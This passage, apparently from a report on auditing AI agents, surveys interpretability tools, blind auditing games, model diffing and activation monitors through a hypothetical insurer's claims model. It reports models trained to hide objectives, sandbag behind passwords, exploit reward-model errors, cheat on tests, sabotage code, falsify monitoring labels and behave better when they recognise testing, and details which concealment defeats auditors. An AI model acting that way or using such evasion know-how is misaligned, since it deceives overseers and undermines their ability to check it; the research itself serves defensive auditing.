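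The method also takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 150,000-token history would produce 75 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of anything longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which tokens to describe.

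### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens also produces words, but it doesn't use a second language model that could make things up. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It relies on the fact that a small change to an activation in the middle of the model alters the activations in the last layer, which determine what the model writes. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each number in the last layer would change for a small change in each number in the middle. The researchers compute this table for many positions in 1,000 prompts and take the average:

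*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*

The average includes effects on both the current token and later ones. To read an activation, software multiplies it by *J* and then applies the step that the model normally uses to convert its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The auditor sees the highest-scoring words, which are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the model is doing in one particular text.

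When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments suggesting that such words affect the model's answers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, continent, currency and language together.

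The lens handles only single tokens, so it can show "supervisor" but not "a supervisor has already agreed". The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to particular prompt positions that corrupt the average. They group similar activations, compute a table for each group and use learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their early tests, this version of the lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

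More fundamentally, most of what a model represents never appears in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the part that does, the model could still write fluently and answer simple factual questions, but it had trouble with multi-step reasoning. If the insurer's model asks for approval as automatically as it follows grammar, the word list might not contain anything about the rule.

### Finding a rule nobody suspects

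Suppose the insurer's model has learned the injury rule instead of the $10,000 limit, and the auditor does not suspect it. The table describes what each tool might show when the agent asks for approval of a $14,000 claim.

| Tool | What the auditor might see | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for large amounts | A high score | The score looks right, and nothing suggests an injury |
| Sparse autoencoder | An active feature that someone has labeled "injury" | It is one of many active features and may have no influence |
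| Attribution graph | A strong arrow from "injury" to the request | The arrow may apply only to this claim |
| Activation oracle | "The claimant was hurt", in answer to a question about the reason | The oracle may have guessed from the text of the claim |
| Natural language autoencoder | Repeated mentions of an injury | The model may just be keeping track of what it has read |
| Jacobian lens | "Injury" near the top of a list of words | The list doesn't say what the word is for |

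The probe fails because its trainer had to choose the property in advance. The other tools can show the word "injury" to an auditor who wasn't looking for it, although the auditor has to ask the oracle a suitably open question. But any model that reads an injury claim will represent the injury, so these tools can suggest what to test, and the auditor still has to test whether the injury affects the decision.

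### Why this does not produce a list of rules

The weights of a probe are easy to read. Anyone who knows that *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1 can calculate the score for any possible activation without running any examples. A language model has billions of weights in many layers, and each layer's result depends on the layers before it, so no single weight has a meaning by itself. Nanda and colleagues say that nearly complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach. Models store many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, sometimes spread over several layers. Agents are even harder to analyze because their behavior also depends on tool calls, random choices and long conversations.

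Researchers can answer some narrow questions from the weights. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that the directions the Jacobian lens uses connect with more of the model's weights than other directions do, in both earlier and later layers. This suggests that many parts of the model can use the concepts those directions represent, but it doesn't show what any of those parts would do with a specific input, such as a $14,000 claim.

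Activations can reveal information stored only in the weights if the right input brings it out. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret, such as a particular word. The secret was in the weights, not the prompt, and the oracles sometimes recovered it from the activations. However, the test prompts were direct requests for the secret. An auditor who doesn't know that a secret exists may never give the model an input that activates it.

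The same method can help somewhat with new versions. The auditor can run the old and new models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other and give the difference to an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that had learned to give risky financial advice, among other things, and the oracle could often identify the subject of the training even when the text was unrelated to it. If the insurer retrained its model, the oracle's answer might be "approval of large payments". The auditor would then know where to test, but not whether the limit was now $10,000 or $15,000.

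In coverage, reading activations is closer to testing than to reading code. If the auditor runs 200 claims through the model, the tools provide information about only those 200. They may reveal much more than the replies alone would, but the auditor still has to guess how the model will treat the next claim.

### How mature the tools are

Probes are the most mature of these tools because researchers can measure their error rates on labeled examples. But those rates hold only for texts similar to the test examples, and most published figures for working systems concern harmful requests from users, not an agent's own intentions. Bauer and colleagues tested their oracles on tasks with known answers and found that even oracles with extra training for specific tasks did no better than simple probes. For natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, nobody yet knows how often the output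 misrepresents what the model is computing.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal in favor of "pragmatic interpretability". The team now picks concrete safety problems, measures progress on them and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. One reason for the change was that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long reasoning and agents, all of which an auditor of agents has to deal with.

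Nanda and colleagues' main example shows that partial understanding can be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. This direction worked better than anything they got from SAEs. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work will eventually succeed, but they regard it as one bet among several.

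Anthropic's team, which had pursued full mechanistic explanation for longer than most, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for doing this, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

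The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. It says that many techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

Lindsey's reasons for the change also explain why auditors can't simply wait for better tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text see less of that reasoning. Anthropic also has more and more incidents to explain, including some in which its models attacked real computer systems, and the explanation often depends on what the model was thinking when it acted.

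## What blind audits of models have found

In an auditing game, researchers train a behavior into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behavior is. This gets around the problem that nobody can compare a tool's description of a model's thinking with the thinking itself. Because the organizers know the behavior, they can count how often the auditors miss it. If they also include normal models, they can count false alarms.

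### A hidden motive behind odd habits

In a 2025 game designed by Sam Marks and colleagues, four teams audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, report that it was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences when answering users and to conceal that it was doing so. One of its habits was putting chocolate in recipes. To win, a team had to discover the motive behind the habits, which was to exploit errors in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

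Four teams are too few to give a success rate, and nobody can repeat a blind audit after learning the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of single runs. Its main weakness was a tendency to stick with an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

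That result is less impressive than it sounds, because four independent runs that each succeed 13 percent of the time would include at least one correct answer about 43 percent of the time. Pooling many runs should do better, unless the runs tend to make the same mistakes or the correct answer is hard to pick out from the wrong ones. Anthropic also developed and tested its agent on the same game, so the agent may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

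Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game, but an outside auditor may not have that data. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game without the training data, using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions. An agent with this tool found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without the tool won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output.

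The choice of layer made this test easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, so it was more useful for explaining odd behavior than for detecting it. Longer training may not help either, because *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that it can make such tools worse at some auditing tasks.

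Plain text search was very effective when the agent searched the right data. Agents that could search only the early training documents, which included the invented study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with full access mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected the problem to have started there.

### Telling altered models from normal ones

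The 2025 game had only one model, and everyone knew something was wrong with it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

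A second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models, using transcripts, special prompts and probes. It classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. In a second phase of 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved normal models too. Probes worked better than reading transcripts, although the distracting habits caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

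Auditors did much better with models that had no training in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two normal ones. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours.

The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But the averages and the overall summary obscured these findings, because even the normal models in this game misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

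### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a larger set of models. They trained one of 14 behaviors into each copy of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviors include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest, which gave four versions of each behavior and 56 models in total.

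The auditor, an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then submits ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, for about 11,600 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs, or about 37 percent in the figures Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026. The table compares this with several other configurations. In an "assisted" version, a second model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

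| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues raw text outside its role as an assistant | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The tool supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
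| Petri | The agent reads conversations that another automated auditor had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On those models, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had the same concealment training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with white-box tools than without them.

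An activation oracle, a white-box tool, worked very well on one model, which expresses skepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up. The oracle raised the auditor's success rate from 0 to 88 percent in the March figures, and from 1 to 14 of 16 runs in the paper. But the auditor did not need the model's activations, since assisted text completion and assisted prefilling each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

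In another case, the planted behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and no white-box tool helped. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behavior. An auditor could try the same method on the insurer's model. If every large claim the model invents involves an injury, the auditor has good reason to test whether injuries affect the model's requests for approval.

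### Why useful tools may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents may not use a tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the unassisted version succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviors instilled by training on documents that the assisted version reliably revealed.

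A tool can also distract the agent. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, so they missed behaviors that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

An agent may have the right evidence and still not work out what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code tailored to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

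A better auditor might do more with the same tools. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, a person succeeded using evidence that the automated agent had collected but not put together. For now, a tool's accuracy in isolation is a poor guide to how much it would help the insurer's auditor.

### How training affects the difficulty

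Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. Nine of the 12 added tools made results worse on the hardest group.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training more closely. They taught small models of about a billion parameters three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They adjusted the training so that the habit was about equally strong across each group of models. White-box tools still found a habit much more easily after some training methods than after others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's ordinary training rather than adding it afterwards.

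The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a habit. Activation oracles identified the habit with 16.3 percent accuracy in these new models, compared with 41.1 percent in models that had learned it directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that researchers often plant behaviors with unnatural-looking text, which leaves traces that tools can detect. A model that learns from another model's ordinary replies wouldn't have those traces.

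These results are discouraging for audits of trained-in procedures. Dennis and colleagues trained their insurance model on conversations written by Claude, which is close to the method of planting a behavior that AuditBench found harder for auditors. The insurer would have no reason to train its model to hide the approval rule, but it couldn't count on the model to explain the rule either. Before any concealment training, AuditBench models trained on conversations revealed their behavior on only about 9 percent of test prompts, versus about 51 percent for models trained on documents.

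The insurer's auditor would have one advantage if the insurer had started from an open model, because the insurer could then provide both the original and the trained model. Comparing the two generally gave the best results in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. A large commercial model often has no natural counterpart to compare it with.

### Weights or queries

In November 2026, two studies by Liu and Yang tested more directly whether auditors need the weights. Both used small networks and other statistical models that predict medical outcomes, all much simpler than a language model.

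*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports audits of networks with 105 to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network learned from records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65, so it rated their risk too low. GPT-6 Astra audited the networks with a tool that ran its calculations. It identified the affected group in all three runs where it could use the weights and all three where it could only ask the network for predictions. Astra also recovered other relationships planted in the data in all 39 runs with the calculation tool, which covered both kinds of access.

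Without that tool, Astra could read a network of 353 weights reliably but not one of 3,457. Computation therefore mattered more than access. The audit may not have needed a language model either. A program that searched combinations of patient characteristics found roughly the right group in under a second, though Liu and Yang designed the search knowing what kind of group they had planted.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang then used real patient data from a large stroke trial to build eight normal models and 24 with one planted flaw each, such as treating an established risk factor as protective. Astra audited each model three times through queries alone and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. A purpose-built program found all 24 flaws. The prompt listed the three kinds of problem to report,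 so the study doesn't show what Astra would find without that list.

Astra also reported many other problems, an average of 10 per run for the flawed models and 17.3 for the normal ones. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that a further check didn't find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, so an auditor could have started there. With a normal model, the first item was often wrong, and an auditor couldn't have told from the list that the model was sound.

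Queries work well on these models partly because each has at most 25 inputs, nearly all of them numbers or yes-or-no answers, so an auditor can change one at a time and see how the output changes. The result may not apply to the insurer's agent, which reads emails from claimants that could contain almost anything. There is also a stronger case for examining a model's internals when the auditor needs to know its motive. In the game with the chocolate recipes, conversation revealed the model's habits, but without the training data, auditing agents rarely found the reason for them unless they could read descriptions of the model's activations.

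### From planted flaws to trained-in procedures

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) studied a problem close to the insurer's. They trained networks to decide whether a radiotherapy planning request could go to an automated system or needed a physicist's attention. A written protocol gave four rules for this decision, so the researchers had a specification to check each network against.

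Several kinds of flaw were deliberately introduced through the training data. In some networks, one rule applied during training only when another rule did too, so the network could learn to ignore the first rule. The insurer's model could confuse large payments with injury claims in the same way. In other networks, a threshold was off by a fixed amount, such as an approval limit of $15,000 instead of $10,000. The remaining flawed networks had a hidden trigger that made them send certain requests to automated planning by mistake.

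Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the raw weights but could not run code. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but only one of the three with a trigger. It also repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights in each. Retraining fixed the networks too but changed nearly every weight. Small edits would help with version control, because an auditor could review a few changed numbers instead of comparing two entire files.

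Opus was much worse at recognizing healthy networks, clearing only two of five without being pressed for an answer. This is a serious weakness in an auditor who has to approve the insurer's agent. Testing the networks against the protocol was enough to reveal every flaw. Querying the networks without access to their weights also found the ignored rules and shifted thresholds faster than reading the weights did.

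Hidden triggers are the best reason to keep working on methods that read weights, because an auditor can't test an input that nobody has thought of. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained language models to read the raw weights of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On a varied set of planted triggers, their tool scored 0.81, which means it would rate a network with a trigger as more suspicious than one without about 81 percent of the time. Chance would be 50 percent.

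The largest network that Nusrat and Nusrat tested had 4,801 parameters. The trained insurance model has eight billion, more than a million times as many, and its input is free text instead of eight numbers. None of these studies tried to recover a whole procedure like the 55-step insurance flowchart from a language model's weights.

Recovering a procedure would be harder than finding a planted behavior because every part has to be right. If a method had a 90 percent chance of correctly recovering each of the six decision points, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 53 percent of the time. An AuditBench agent needs just one correct guess out of ten and is not penalized for the wrong ones. An auditor who reported nine false rules for the insurer's agent would create a lot of work for whoever had to check them.

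But the insurer knows what it meant to teach, so its auditor usually wouldn't have to recover the procedure from scratch. The auditor can turn each rule in the flowchart into test claims, as Nusrat and Nusrat did with their protocol. These tests won't cover every possible claim, but they check the intended rules better than a blind search of the weights would.

Blind audits are more relevant to behavior that the flowchart doesn't mention, such as discouraging claimants from appealing. The auditor has no specification for such behavior and may not know there is anything to find. The AuditBench results apply most directly to this situation. Even the best tool missed the planted behavior in 42 percent of runs.

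## Which route keeps up with larger systems and faster releases

Each of those blind audits examined a fixed version of a model, but companies keep replacing their models and harnesses. Whether auditors can keep up depends on how much more work an audit takes as the system grows, and how much of that work they have to repeat after a change.

### More code than people can read

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the change added 1,009,272 lines at a cost of about $165,000. If a careful reader gets through 500 lines an hour, reading the new code once would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and it would take 156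 such readers to keep up.

Sumner, who works at Anthropic, read much of the code alongside the original, but relied heavily on checking the process that produced it. At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed lines, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When a mistake kept happening, Sumner changed the instructions. For example, when Claude was putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that didn't compile and justifying its workarounds in long comments, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

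The finished code passed Bun's entire test suite of more than a million checks. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, or about one per 53,000 lines, but gives no error rates for the reviewers. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside an assertion, a check meant for developers. Zig runs such a line in every build, while Rust leaves the whole assertion out of the released program. If the code that requests a supervisor's approval in the insurer's harness were inside an assertion like that, it would run in test builds but be missing from the version that pays claims.

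Translation is also an unusually easy case, because the old program and its tests define the right result. A new claims harness would have no such reference. Even so, Cisco plans to work at this scale, with a two-person team rewriting 98 percent of its old code within two years, according to thezvi in *AI #193*.

A large volume of code matters less if a small, trusted program can check it. Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. A mathematician who trusts Lean can rely on either version after reading only the theorem and its definitions. An insurer could similarly require every rewrite of its harness to include a formal proof that the new code follows the approval rule. The specification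 the auditor has to read could then stay the same through many rewrites.

### The cost of reading a larger model

The time needed to train an activation oracle has grown roughly in proportion to model size, from 10 processor-hours for eight billion parameters to 90 for 70 billion. At that rate, training one for a trillion-parameter model would take about 1,300 hours and cost about $3,200, at the $2.50 an hour that Dennis and colleagues assume for a rented processor. This is a rough extrapolation, and very large models need more expensive equipment, but a company that sells such a model could easily afford several times as much. Working out what the oracle's answers mean and how often they are wrong is likely to cost more than training it.

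Some researchers now think that auditors can study a model's neurons directly, without training a tool first. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number. The model multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to its activations. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters.

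Several findings support this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which an auditor would have to train first. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Using a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, which is an easier test than telling apart two similar insurance claims.

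Larger models still leave more to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Testing every neuron in a model can take a lot of work, even with a single question. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" This produced 1.89 million replies, which Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled and no person checked. Dennis and colleagues built their insurance model from Qwen3-8B, so an auditor repeating the test on it with 100 different claims instead of the one question would need about 189 million replies.

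That would still test only one neuron at a time. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else when combined with another. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion possible pairs of neurons.

How much of this work an auditor must repeat depends on the new version. If the insurer fine-tunes the same base model again, many of the tools should carry over. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) found that sparse autoencoders trained on base models can reproduce the activations of the chat versions about as well as those of the base models. But fine-tuning changed when and how strongly features became active, so error rates measured on the old version may be wrong for the new one. If the insurer switches to a different base model,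 the auditor has to train the tools again.

### Comparing two versions

Model diffing could spare auditors from starting again with every new version. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* likens it to following a large program through its small changes instead of reading a million lines. But retraining can change nearly every weight, so the auditor has to look for patterns in the differences instead of reading each edit, as they could with code.

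One method relies on singular value decomposition, or SVD, which splits the change in a table of weights into simple parts:

Δ*W* = *W*_new − *W*_base = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input, *v*, and adds one direction to the output, *u*. The number σ is the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first. If there were two parts with strengths of 5 and 1, the first would account for 25/26 of the squared size of the change, or about 96 percent. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the first part in every table. The hope is that this part holds a planted behavior and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it.

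The researchers tried this on the 56 AuditBench models. They asked each reduced model 15 questions about unusual traits it might have, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98 percent of the models that learned their behavior from documents, but for only 18 to 38 percent of those that learned it from conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, reports the same pattern. It also reports that adversarial decoding, a black-box method, did about as well. Adversarial decoding exaggerates the differences between the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, which exposes words that the new model favors but rarely writes. The method can work without the base model by using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

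The SVD method would probably do poorly on the insurer's model, which learned from conversations. The AuditBench models also learned through LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation and restricts each change to a small number of parts. Dennis and colleagues had to adjust all the weights because LoRA had taught procedures poorly in an earlier study of theirs. A procedure may therefore be spread over too many parts for the first one to reveal much. The SVD researchers got a similar result with the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had dozens of planted biases. Keeping one part revealed none of them, and keeping two or three parts revealed only three biases.

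In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that this comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. If fine-tuning also reuses existing functions for procedures, an auditor could describe the base model's neurons once and then look for the ones that each new version uses differently.

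They also studied "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget something. Inc. Russia reports that 14 of 23 models still gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most of the questions they had supposedly forgotten. The researchers partly restored the lost knowledge by changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons. A rule that training has suppressed could return under the right conditions, whereas a deleted line of code is gone from the new version.

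Retraining from the base model, as Dennis and colleagues do, avoids carrying anything over from the previous version. But it makes successive versions harder to compare, because their weights also differ for incidental reasons, such as the order of the training examples. Continuing from the old weights should make them easier to compare, but could leave the old limit hidden in the model.

Auditors also have to rerun some methods for each behavior they suspect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3 to 25 percent of a model's parameters toward a particular behavior. The behavior then becomes more noticeable in models that already had it than in those that didn't, although training too many parameters removes the difference. Testing a model that changes every night for 20 suspected behaviors would take 7,300 training runs a year.

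### Testing after each retraining

Dennis and colleagues' 50-scenario spot check is much simpler and takes about five minutes once the model is loaded. The calculation that gave 1.5 percent for 200 clean trials also gives the highest failure rate *p* that *n* clean trials leave plausible at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 50 trials, *p* is 5.8 percent. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims above $10,000 a month, it could still make up to 58 unapproved payments a month after a clean result. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does. At the speed Dennis and colleagues report, 3,000 trials take five hours on one server, while retraining the model takes less than an hour.

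Those 3,000 trials would also cover only one rule. Claims that test the payment limit provide little evidence about whether the agent reviews coverage before making an offer. Ten separate rules might need 30,000 trials, or 50 hours. Adding servers would shorten the wait but wouldn't make the trials more varied. If one model writes all the test claims, they may all miss the same kinds of cases, and the calculation will then overstate how much the auditor has learned.

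A 50-scenario check is also poor at detecting a decline. The insurance model failed 9 percent of its conversations, so the insurer should expect some failures even from an equally good new version. If it rejected any version that failed nine or more of the 50 scenarios, it would wrongly reject an equally good version about 3 percent of the time, but would catch a version with twice the failure rate only about 56 percent of the time.

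A limit in harness code needs no new trials after the model is retrained, but a limit in the weights does. The rules whose violation would do the most harm take the most work to verify once they move into the weights.

### False alarms in daily use

An insurer could monitor the model's activations while it runs instead of testing every rule in advance. *Watch the Weights* builds such a monitor from the strongest parts of the weight difference. The monitor flags a response when the activations line up with the directions that training changed. On models with a hidden trigger that bypassed their safety training, it stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1.2 percent.

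Suppose a company's agents take a million steps a day, ten of which are harmful. The monitor catches all ten, and a person spends two minutes on each alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 12,000 | 1 in 1,201 | 400 hours |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 51 | 17 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 40 minutes |

At a rate of 1.2 percent, the company would need 50 people working eight-hour days to read the alarms. A rate of 0.05 percent would match the total share of exchanges that Anthropic's system for blocking weapons requests flagged in production. A second monitor could screen the alarms, but it would remove few of the false ones if it made the same mistakes as the first.

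The insurer might get even more alarms than this. Training probably changed its model most by teaching it the claims procedure, so a monitor for newly trained behavior could raise alarms on ordinary claims.

### Checking the automated auditors

At these volumes, both routes depend on other models. Sumner trusted copies of Claude to review what Claude had written, and Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. But Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes cases from July 2026 in which frontier models sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor AI, so an auditor can't assume that a model is trying to report honestly.

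Automation still helps code review more than weight reading, because a report about code is easier to check. One of Sumner's reviewers warned that a piece of code would free the same memory twice and named the two places. An engineer can read both or write a test that triggers the crash. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) adds a small set of trained weights that makes a model describe how fine-tuning changed it. If this method produced a report that the insurer's model now requests approval above $15,000, the auditor could confirm it only by testing the model, which would again require the 3,000 trials.

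Reports that find nothing wrong are harder to check on either route. In code, someone can delete an approval check and see whether the automated reviewer notices. Planting a fault in weights is a less reliable test. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces that simple tools can detect, and warned that such models may be unrealistic test cases.

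Companies can also limit how much code people must review. If the insurer put its approval check, daily cap and payment log in a separate service of a few hundred lines, a person could review every change to it. Claude could then rewrite the rest of the harness every night, as long as only this service held the credentials to make payments.
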